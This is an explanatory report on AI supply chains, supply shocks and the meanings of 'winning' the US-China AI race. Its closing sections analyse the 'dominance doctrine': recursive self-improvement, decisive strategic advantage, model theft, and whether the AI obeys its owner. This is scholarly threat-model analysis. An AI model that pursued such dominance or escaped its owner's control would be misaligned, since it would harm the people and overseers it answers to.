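# Can One Supply Shock Decide the AI Race, and What Would Winning It Mean?

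## The contestants, the AI supply chain and supply shocks

"The AI race" usually means the competition between the United States and China, and between companies in both countries, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and put it to use. Many who use the phrase expect computing power (compute) to decide the outcome. Compute comes from specialised chips, which depend on a long chain of suppliers, some of them irreplaceable. This report asks whether a single supply shock (a sudden loss of some input through accident, war or a deliberate cut-off) could decide the race, and what winning it would mean.

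Whether one supply shock can decide the AI race depends on what winning means. If winning means being first to build an AI system that can speed up its own development, a chip shortage lasting a few months might make a country lose the race if it came at the wrong moment. If winning means getting more out of AI over twenty years, in factories, hospitals and armies, the same shortage would be one bad year out of twenty. What counts as winning also depends on supply shocks, because a country that a rival could stop by withholding one material has not won yet, however good its models are.

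### The contestants

The two state contestants are the US and Chinese governments. Neither builds frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) itself, but both influence the race through money, permits and trade rules. China has put more than $150 billion into the AI supply chain since 2014, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The US relies heavily on export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. Since October 2022, these have covered advanced AI chips bound for China.

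AI companies compete with domestic rivals at least as hard as with foreign ones. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete for customers, researchers and chips. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai build models, and Huawei designs chips. Companies with leading models often do not own the chips they use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs.

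A country's companies also don't always agree with its government. In January 2026, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the sale "a big mistake". *TSMC Risk*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, took the opposite view, arguing that China has a reason to leave Taiwanese factories alone if it depends on them and on American chips.

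### What compute is for

AI companies use compute to train models, to run them and to do research. In training, a program works through trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explains that developers then train the model further on curated examples and on tasks with known solutions. Running the finished model, called inference, takes compute for every answer a user gets and every step an AI agent takes. Research takes compute because engineers test ideas in many smaller runs before they commit to a large one. Many chips can do any of this work, so a company that runs short has to choose. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists the options: tighter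 limits on customers, higher prices, less research, smaller models or a worse product. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic made users' allowances run out faster at peak hours. Newer chips have increased inference capacity more than the growth in total compute suggests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) gives that figure for AI agents, compared with growth of 2.6 times in compute as a whole.

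Compute alone is not enough. ARI also counts energy, data and talent, and judges that China may have the advantage in all three.

### The supply chain of one AI chip

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. Google is second with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it has used mainly in its own data centres. Neither company manufactures its chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that designers send their blueprints to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms.

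Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be a useful measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Other estimates use Nvidia's newer B300 as the reference in the same way. Both units measure theoretical speed, and actual performance can differ. Measured in H100 equivalents, shares can change quickly. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, Google's supply partner, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

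The foundry needs machines that can draw the design on silicon. For the finest features, which are smaller than a virus, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV machines, which weigh 165 tons each. If ASML stopped shipping new machines, a foundry could keep producing with the ones it has, as long as it could still get parts and servicing, but it couldn't expand.

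Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan, at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its plants, called fabs, print many copies of the chip design on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut the wafer into dies, the pieces that do the calculating. The work needs rooms cleaner than an operating theatre because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC's first fab in Arizona is already producing chips, and the company plans five more there, but Stratechery notes that the Arizona chips go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

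Estimates of TSMC's market share depend on how analysts define the market. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) covers all contract chipmaking, including old and cheap chips. IDC (2026) uses a wider definition that includes firms manufacturing their own designs, and expects TSMC to have 44% of that market this year. Both estimates understate TSMC's share of AI chips, because it makes nearly all the leading ones, whoever designed them, with the exception of Huawei's.

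High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the calculating dies and is the most expensive part of the chip. Manufacturers make it by stacking layers of ordinary working memory, called DRAM, so that data can reach the processor fast enough. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so an AI boom makes phones and laptops more expensive. More than 20 sizeable firms made memory in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted most of them. Today SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply HBM. China's CXMT had 10% of the whole DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), but it does not appear among the HBM suppliers. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported the investment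 firm Bernstein's estimate, based on export statistics, that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion.

Packaging joins the dies and the memory on a single base. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS). It expanded CoWoS from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and IDC reports a target of 125,000.

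Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A designer short of logic wafers could try to outbid phone makers for theirs, though TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest AI chips, have been full since late 2025. Outbidding other buyers for packaging or HBM would have gained little, because the four companies already took nearly all of the supply. In the same analysis, the dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. If the fabs stopped today and packaging carried on, deliveries could continue for nearly four months.

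The finished chips go into data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes 24 months from approval to running chips, though OpenAI switched on the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. Electricity is the usual cause of delay. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and AI data centres together draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State at its peak. In North America, large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Developers who give up on the grid and order big gas turbines wait two to three years or more. Electricity is still not a chokepoint in the strict sense, meaning a step that one firm or country controls and that others cannot quickly replace. Many firms generate power, in many places, and China produces nearly two and a half times as much as the United States.

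| Step | Largest holders | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design (compute shipped by the five largest designers) | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | Q4 2025 | Voronoi |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100% | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Contract chipmaking, all chips | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC (China) 5% | Q3 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC about 90% | 2026 | CNAS |
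| High-bandwidth memory, by revenue | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, whose process is in nearly every major AI chip | 2026 | CNAS |

Most of these firms are outside both contestants' territory. The United States leads in design and hosted about three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, but the machines come from the Netherlands, the dies from Taiwan and most of the memory from South Korea.

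### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is the chips already installed, and the flow is the new chips added each month or year. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to get from sale to use, about 16 million of those were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. The flow is large compared with these totals. Figures for the last quarter of 2025 in Voronoi's data graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100 equivalents, more than a fifth of all sales up to the end of that year.

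The compute sold each quarter has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). If that growth is steady and few chips wear out, the total stock of compute grows at the same rate. Chips more than a year old then make up 1/2.5, or 40%, of the stock, and chips more than two years old make up 16%. So if all deliveries stopped for a year, the world would end that year with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, even with every existing chip still running.

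Losing the supply of new chips takes effect slowly, because the chips already installed remain largely useful in the meantime. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip was still being used to train frontier models 3.9 years after its release. A power loss or an attack on data centres affects installed chips the same day.

### Three kinds of supply shock

Some shocks raise costs for every buyer, as the memory shortage of 2025 did when some DRAM prices rose by more than 600%. If a shock stopped all deliveries everywhere, the ratio between two countries' stocks would not change. In practice, some buyers suffer more than others, depending heavily on their place in the queue. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. When demand came back, other customers had taken their production slots, and otherwise finished cars sat in factory lots waiting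 for parts worth a few dollars. CNAS cites an estimate that this cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. TSMC now reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower prices.

Other shocks hit only one side. The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 disrupted ports in the United Arab Emirates, where American firms are building data centres, and Iran's military publicly threatened OpenAI's site there. A strike on that site would reduce an American company's compute without damaging any data centre in China. How much a one-sided loss matters depends on the size of the lead and the length of the interruption. If a country with ten times its rival's compute received no new compute while the rival's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rival would catch up in about two and a half years. With a threefold lead, it would catch up in 14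 months.

Contestants can also inflict a shock on each other, as America has done with export controls. China could do something similar with heavy rare earths, metals used in the magnets in data-centre cooling equipment. It processed 99% of the world's supply in 2023, according to ARI. A deliberate cut-off differs from an accidental one because the side that imposes it chooses when it starts and can lift it again, so it can bargain with the threat alone. The target can stockpile, retaliate or build a replacement. Huawei, for example, lost access to TSMC and now makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

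One event can belong to more than one of these kinds. Stratechery argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without an invasion. Such a strike would be aimed at a rival, but it would also cut off almost every buyer of advanced chips in the world, including Chinese firms that use Nvidia's.

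## What people mean by winning the AI race

People use "winning the AI race" to mean at least six different things. Some mean being first to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field). Others mean keeping the best models for years, holding the largest share of the world market, adopting AI fastest at home, gaining military superiority, or writing the rules that other countries follow. A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another.

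In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that "China is going to win the AI race", and later said it was "nanoseconds behind America". Hussain (2025), in *Who is winning the global tech race?*, described the second remark as a softening of the first. Both remarks could be true, since a country slightly behind in models could still win in factories or foreign markets.

The US government has used nearly all of these meanings together. The White House put "Winning the Race" on the cover of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In the introduction, it describes a race for "global dominance" and says this matters because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan also calls for the most powerful AI systems, faster adoption at home and exports of American technology. It compares the contest with the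 space race but names no event, such as a moon landing, that would end it.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races between the United States and China. The first is to innovate, which they define as reaching AGI. The next three are to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to build the technology that the rest of the world uses. The last, which Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid, is a "race to the bottom" on safety. They think the United States may have a narrow lead in the first race and a far weaker position in the others. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Kahl predicted that there may be no overall winner. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad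 and put AI into machines and factories.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) lists four fronts: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience, which means staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side conclusively wins, but still urges the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. These positions are compatible because even a temporary lead can be useful, and Anthropic wants to use this one to shape norms and negotiate with China over safety. But the company also writes of a chance to "lock in" the lead, which is hard to reconcile with an ongoing contest.

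| Meaning of winning | Evidence of a win | Could the winner lose it again? | Effect of a supply shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to AGI or superintelligence | Outside testers confirm that one side has it and no rival does | Being first is permanent, but the benefit may end when rivals follow | Potentially decisive if it hits only the leader, late in a close race |
| Lasting lead in model ability | The best rival model trails by a year or more, for several years | Yes, through copying or a rival's growth in compute | Large against a lead of a few months, small against one of two years |
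| World market share | One country's chips, models and applications handle most of the world's AI use | Yes, within months for models and over years for data centres | Large if exporters cannot deliver and a rival can |
| Fastest adoption at home | AI does more of the country's work and raises productivity more than elsewhere | Rivals can overtake, but the winner keeps what it has built | Small at first, growing with the length of the shortage |
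| Military superiority | Victory in war, or rivals that back down without one | Yes | Small at first if the armed forces get compute before civilians |
| Setting the rules | Other countries put its standards into their laws and purchases | Yes, usually slowly | Mostly indirect, through its reputation as a supplier |

### Reaching AGI or superintelligence first

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Americans tend to define the race as a race to AGI. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, he asks how anyone would know that a company had reached it. Models improve step by step, and the step that crosses into AGI might not be obvious. Companies and experts don't agree on a definition of "smart" either, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* points out. The terms have since become even less precise, and Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The ‘AI Arms Race’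 is Unhinged* that the White House now uses "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general. They argue that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked.

A narrower definition of winning would be building the first AI system that can carry out an AI company's research without human researchers, from choosing experiments to building a better successor. That would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Outsiders might learn of it only months later, so two companies could each believe they were first.

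Froman also asks whether being first would matter if the other country arrived six months later. It would if the first system gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals and keep them from recovering. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts this. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely and points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. He prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which includes spreading the technology through society as well as building good models. The value of being first depends largely on how easily others can repeat a breakthrough. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) identify this as one of the hidden assumptions in the debate in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

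Timing matters most under this meaning. According to Froman, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, estimated in 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. If the leader's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year and all its deliveries stop for three months, it ends that period with about 80% of the compute it would otherwise have had. If the lost deliveries never arrive, its compute stays three months behind schedule. Its models may fall behind by less, because researchers can still find better methods on the chips they have. Even so, a three-month halt in deliveries could erase much of a three-month lead if the rival's deliveries continued.

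### Keeping the best models

A lead in model ability is easier to observe than AGI. Evaluators can give two countries' models the same tests and work out the model lag, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The White House wants America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" but doesn't say by what margin. Anthropic gives a margin of 12 to 24 months, which evaluators could check. In its preferred scenario for 2028, American companies release models that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030.

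Nobody has a lead of that size now. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a gap of two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. Such figures depend on the tests and on which models evaluators can use. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, so a comparison of publicly available models would have left it out.

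A country can lose this kind of lead without doing anything wrong, because its rivals may find better methods, obtain more chips, or use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to gain part of its ability cheaply. Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation would make the lead grow, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, and better models then help with the research. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, since the controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. The argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

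If ability followed compute exactly, a three-month halt would set the leader back three months, and erasing a two-year lead would take a halt of about two years that affected only the leader. A country with a long lead could therefore stay ahead through most supply shocks, while a country only two or three months ahead could be less confident of doing so.

### The largest share of the world market

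Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said that in defining a win, "the metric is market share." Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that he meant the whole AI stack, from chips to models to applications. Sacks, quoted by Kahl and Mitre, said that the US would be winning if 80% of the world used the American stack and losing if 80% used Chinese technology, which leaves the outcomes in between undefined.

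Krishnan suggested counting the tokens that models process, but conceded that this would be difficult, and Chinese usage is especially hard to measure. The result would also depend on how the tokens were attributed. If a company in Indonesia ran a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in a data centre owned by Amazon, its tokens would be credited to China in a count by model but to the United States in a count by chip. Measuring revenue would give another answer, because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, treats the race as a contest over who will build the infrastructure, or "token supply chain", for the world's key regions.

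Whether winning means having the best models or the largest market share affects what a government should do about chip exports. Anthropic's Amodei argued that selling American chips to China defeats the purpose if the goal is market share, because the chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Krishnan countered that such sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. Krishnan's case is strongest if winning means selling the most chips, and Amodei's is strongest if it means having the best models. The White House plan calls both for exporting American hardware, models and applications to every country willing to join an American AI alliance and for denying advanced compute to adversaries.

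Market share among AI models can change very fast. The Asia Society cites 2025 data from Cursor, a coding tool that offers many models, in which the most popular model changed nearly every month. Data centres last longer, and their owners are committed to their choice of chips for years. A supply shock would therefore affect new buyers first. If American suppliers could not deliver, a customer might turn to Huawei, but Huawei ships far too little compute to replace them. Open-weight models are less exposed, since customers who already have a copy and the chips to run it can keep using it whatever happens to the developer.

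### Adoption at home and China's stated aims

China's government has published much more specific aims for adoption than for the other meanings of winning. In August 2025 the State Council, China's executive branch, issued its "AI+" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*. The policy lists six fields in which China should "take the lead" in integrating AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it wants China to have fully entered a "smart society" by 2035. The policy sets no target for overtaking American models.

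These percentages would make a poor test of winning. The State Council counts AI phones, connected cars, home appliances and wearables among the smart devices, so China could reach 90% because people replaced their phones, with little change in how anyone works. Robot counts are also imperfect. Froman reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, but such a robot can weld the same joint all day without AI. Productivity would be better evidence. The White House set no national target like China's, but it asked agencies and industry to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. It also admitted that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, had become the main obstacle to benefiting from AI.

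Unlike with market share, both countries can succeed at adoption. A Chinese factory that uses AI well doesn't prevent an American hospital from doing the same, though it may take customers from an American factory. Existing systems would keep running during a pause in chip deliveries. Froman thinks China's factory applications need much less compute than large chatbots, so a chip shortage might slow them less. A long shortage would still limit how many more factories could adopt AI.

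China still aims to build the best models. According to the news site Futurism, the State Council wanted in 2017 for China's AI industry to reach a "world-leading level" of competitiveness by 2030. The draft economic plan for 2026–2030 went further by including AGI. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reported that China would explore paths to AGI. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no consequential national policy document had mentioned AGI before.

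The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* nevertheless concludes from the plan that Beijing puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier, and the Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the government's tone "remarkably subdued". Published plans are weak evidence of what leaders privately want. A government short of advanced chips has a good reason to emphasise applications even if it would prefer to lead in models, and Froman leaves open whether China chose its strategy or had no alternative. CSIS reports a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026, which suggests that China also wants more compute.

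The *15th Five-Year Plan* also sets a goal of technological self-reliance, which Krishnan's market share and Anthropic's four fronts leave out. It calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other weak points in supply chains, and for high-performance Chinese AI chips. China would meet this goal if it could keep making competitive chips and models after foreign suppliers cut it off. The White House shares part of the goal, since it wants more chips made in America to protect its supply chains from foreign rivals. A supply shock can help or hurt a contestant under the six meanings in the table, but it would also directly test whether a country is self-reliant.

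### Military superiority

The White House wrote in the Action Plan that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to keep its global military preeminence. China's new five-year plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, including AI and unmanned systems, according to the defence publisher Janes. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

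Only a war would fully test who had won the AI race, and a government that waited for one would find out too late. The White House asked the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption in American and foreign security services. Those comparisons can show who uses more AI, but not how well it would work in combat.

The military value of a lead in AI models depends on how fast the armed forces can put a new model to use. Anthropic believes a government controlling a new model could deploy the model's military capabilities "in weeks, not years". Kahl and Mitre describe a slower process in the United States, where security agencies lack early access to the latest models and procurement is slow. If the American armed forces need a year to introduce a model and China's need three months, a six-month American lead would end before American forces could use the model.

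The armed forces might feel a chip shortage later than civilian users do, because the Action Plan recommends agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing resources in a national emergency. Priority access would not help if an attack destroyed the data centres, or if the shortage also affected chips for weapons and communications.

### Setting the rules

The American and Chinese governments both want other countries to adopt their ideas about how to build and use AI. The White House wants American officials to promote American values and resist Chinese influence in the bodies that set international standards. China's State Council describes AI as an "international public good" and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it. It also promises an open-source ecosystem and help for poorer countries.

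China and the United States have begun to gather members, though neither group is a settled bloc yet. Caixin's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) reports that China brought 29 countries together in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Washington has its own AI Opportunity Statement and has reportedly warned the statement's signatories that they cannot belong to both.

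Counting members would be easy but not very informative, because joining an organisation requires little commitment. Laws and public contracts would be stronger evidence, since they show which safety tests a country requires, which technical standards its ministries specify and whose certificates they accept. Governments can change these requirements, but companies that have built products around one standard will resist. A supply shock has no direct effect on the requirements, but it could weaken a country's influence if its partners had agreed to its rules in return for chips that the country then failed to deliver.

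### An example: better American models and more users for Chinese ones

Suppose that the best American model stays six months ahead of the best Chinese one throughout a year, while American models' share of the world's tokens falls from 80% to 65% and Chinese open-weight models' share rises from 20% to 35%. These numbers are invented, but 2026 has shown a similar pattern. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that the top American systems still did better on benchmarks, while Chinese laboratories increasingly won customers abroad through lower prices. In April, according to the Asia Society, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, were Chinese. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use.

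| Meaning of winning | Who is ahead in December | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First to AGI or superintelligence | United States, but nobody has won | Its best model is probably closer to the goal |
| Lasting lead in model ability | United States | Its six-month lead is half the minimum that Anthropic wants |
| World market share | United States, with China gaining | The size of its lead depends on whether one counts models or chips |
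| Fastest adoption at home | Unknown | Worldwide token counts don't show how much useful work AI does in either country |
| Military superiority | Unknown | Either army might be faster at putting new models to use |
| Setting the rules | Unknown, with a possible gain for China | More foreign users may lead to more interest in Chinese standards |

American models start the year with exactly Sacks's 80% of the market and end it well below that. But if all American models and half of the Chinese ones run on American chips, the share running on American chips falls from 90% to 82.5%, so the United States is still winning by Sacks's standard. American companies may also be growing quickly despite their models' smaller share. If the world's total use of AI tripled during the year, American models would process about 2.4 times as many tokens in December as in January.

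A supply shock in the middle of that year could make these results differ more. If all deliveries of new chips stopped in July, American companies would have to divide their existing compute between research and customers. If they protected research, they might keep their six-month lead but lose customers to Chinese models running on chips that other companies already owned. Giving customers priority might preserve their market share but let the lead shrink. Chinese developers would face the same choice with less compute, though anyone who had already downloaded their models could keep using them.

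## Theories of how an early lead could become lasting power

People who expect the AI race to have a permanent winner think that even a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of that term, which requires an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

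### The argument step by step

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and collects statements by people who hold it. The argument goes roughly as follows.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | AI can do the whole job, including choosing which experiments to run |
| The leader's advantage grows | Better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, and rivals cannot copy the results in time |
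| The leader gains economic, cyber or military superiority | Factories, armed forces and companies can put new inventions to use quickly |
| Rivals cannot resist | Nuclear deterrence fails, and nobody attacks the leader beforehand |
| The leader stays in charge | The AI does what its owner wants |

The argument holds only if all five steps work. If each had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all five working would be about 17%. But the steps are linked, because very fast progress in AI research would make the later ones easier.

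Supporters differ on what the winner should do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI research accelerated enough. He wanted the United States to use such a lead to offer China a deal. The United States would leave the Chinese government alone and share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on building its own. Others expect the winner to shut down rival AI programmes by force or threats.

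### When a lead widens and when it closes

Whether a lead grows depends on two opposing effects. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. But once AI does the research, each gain in its efficiency also adds researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the equation that several recent models use, which comes from the economics of growth:

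rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and usually less, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency (L = C × A), and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. With a fixed amount of compute, progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Many researchers write this condition as the ratio r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1.

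Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes research about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6. The next doubling then takes 25% more time if it requires 1.9 times as much work as the last, but 20% less time if it requires only 1.2 times as much. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes six months, and a follower with the same chips and talent starts six months later and learns nothing from the leader. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's AI is as the follower's.

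| Months since the leader started | Each doubling takes 25% longer | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.6 |

If a follower's models stay exactly six months behind the leader's, the gap in ability still grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when it slows. Even then, the follower never quite catches up unless it copies something or works faster than the leader did.

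In the last column, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 30 months. Ord shows that the usual equation makes this look too easy. Progress comes in rounds, since researchers have to design, train and test one system before it can help with the next. Efficiency could become infinite by a particular date only if the length of these rounds shrank toward zero. Ord thinks this very unlikely, because every way of improving AI probably needs some minimum amount of time.

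Even if each round had a minimum length, a lead could still be dangerous. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up, settle into very fast exponential growth and then level off near some ceiling. If efficiency doubled every month during the fast phase, a six-month lead would make the leader 64 times as efficient as the follower. A follower heading for the same ceiling would reach it six months after the leader. The leader would have to turn its advantage into lasting power before the follower caught up, unless the follower's methods had a lower ceiling.

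Because the calculation holds compute constant, this acceleration would continue if deliveries of new chips halted, but not if the leader lost the use of its installed chips. If an attack or a power failure stopped all of the leader's research for three months, its advantage at month 24 in the last column would be 2.4 times instead of 8.6.

Nobody knows whether r is above 1. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but advises preparing for the possibility. The post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models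 fall on both sides of 1. It also criticises the data behind these estimates. For example, researchers often measure effort by counting papers, which misses ideas that AI companies take from universities or other fields.

Much depends on how far a shortage of compute would hold back AI researchers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would make progress only 25 times faster if compute stayed the same. That is equivalent to a λ of about 0.47, at which progress would accelerate only if each doubling of efficiency took less than about 1.4 times as much work as the one before. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments need a lot of compute and that training a new system takes months, but they see possible ways around both problems. If the ways around the compute needed for experiments fail, a chip shortage would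 slow an intelligence explosion.

Recent forecasts also predict less explosive progress than earlier ones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before then. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, projects that software will improve very fast but more slowly than exponentially. With such growth, a lead could be valuable for a while without widening indefinitely.

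### Knowledge leaks to rivals

Real followers don't have to discover everything for themselves, as the follower in the table did. AI Futures Project points out that companies learn from rivals by using their models, reading their papers and hiring their staff, which helps to explain why the big companies are within about a year of each other. Secrecy would limit this learning, but many researchers would quit if a government enforced it by moving them to a military base and taking away their phones.

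A spy could also steal a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a security scale from 1 to 5, on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. They put AI companies at 2 or 3 and doubt that a few months' work would raise them to 4 or 5. A thief would still need the chips to run the model and the skill to improve it. Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, doesn't require a break-in.

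The best reply, from a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* at the online forum LessWrong, is that spies and job-hopping engineers pass on ideas at an ordinary human pace. They wouldn't work 100 times faster just because the leader was making progress 100 times as fast as normal. In the accelerating example, a follower who received every discovery after three months would still be 3.5 times behind at month 24, although that is much better than 8.6 times. The reply is weaker against theft of the model itself, since a stolen model contains all the progress up to that day. Leaks therefore make a growing lead less likely without ruling it out, and protecting the model file could matter as much to the leader as speed.

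### Turning better AI into economic dominance

A country with better AI might become dominant by growing faster, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that AI and robots could make growth accelerate, because an economy could turn its output into more workers. In the essay's simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. If one economy starts twice as large as another and grows at 10% a year at first, it will be three times as large after five years and 11 times as large after nine. The model leaves out trade and copying.

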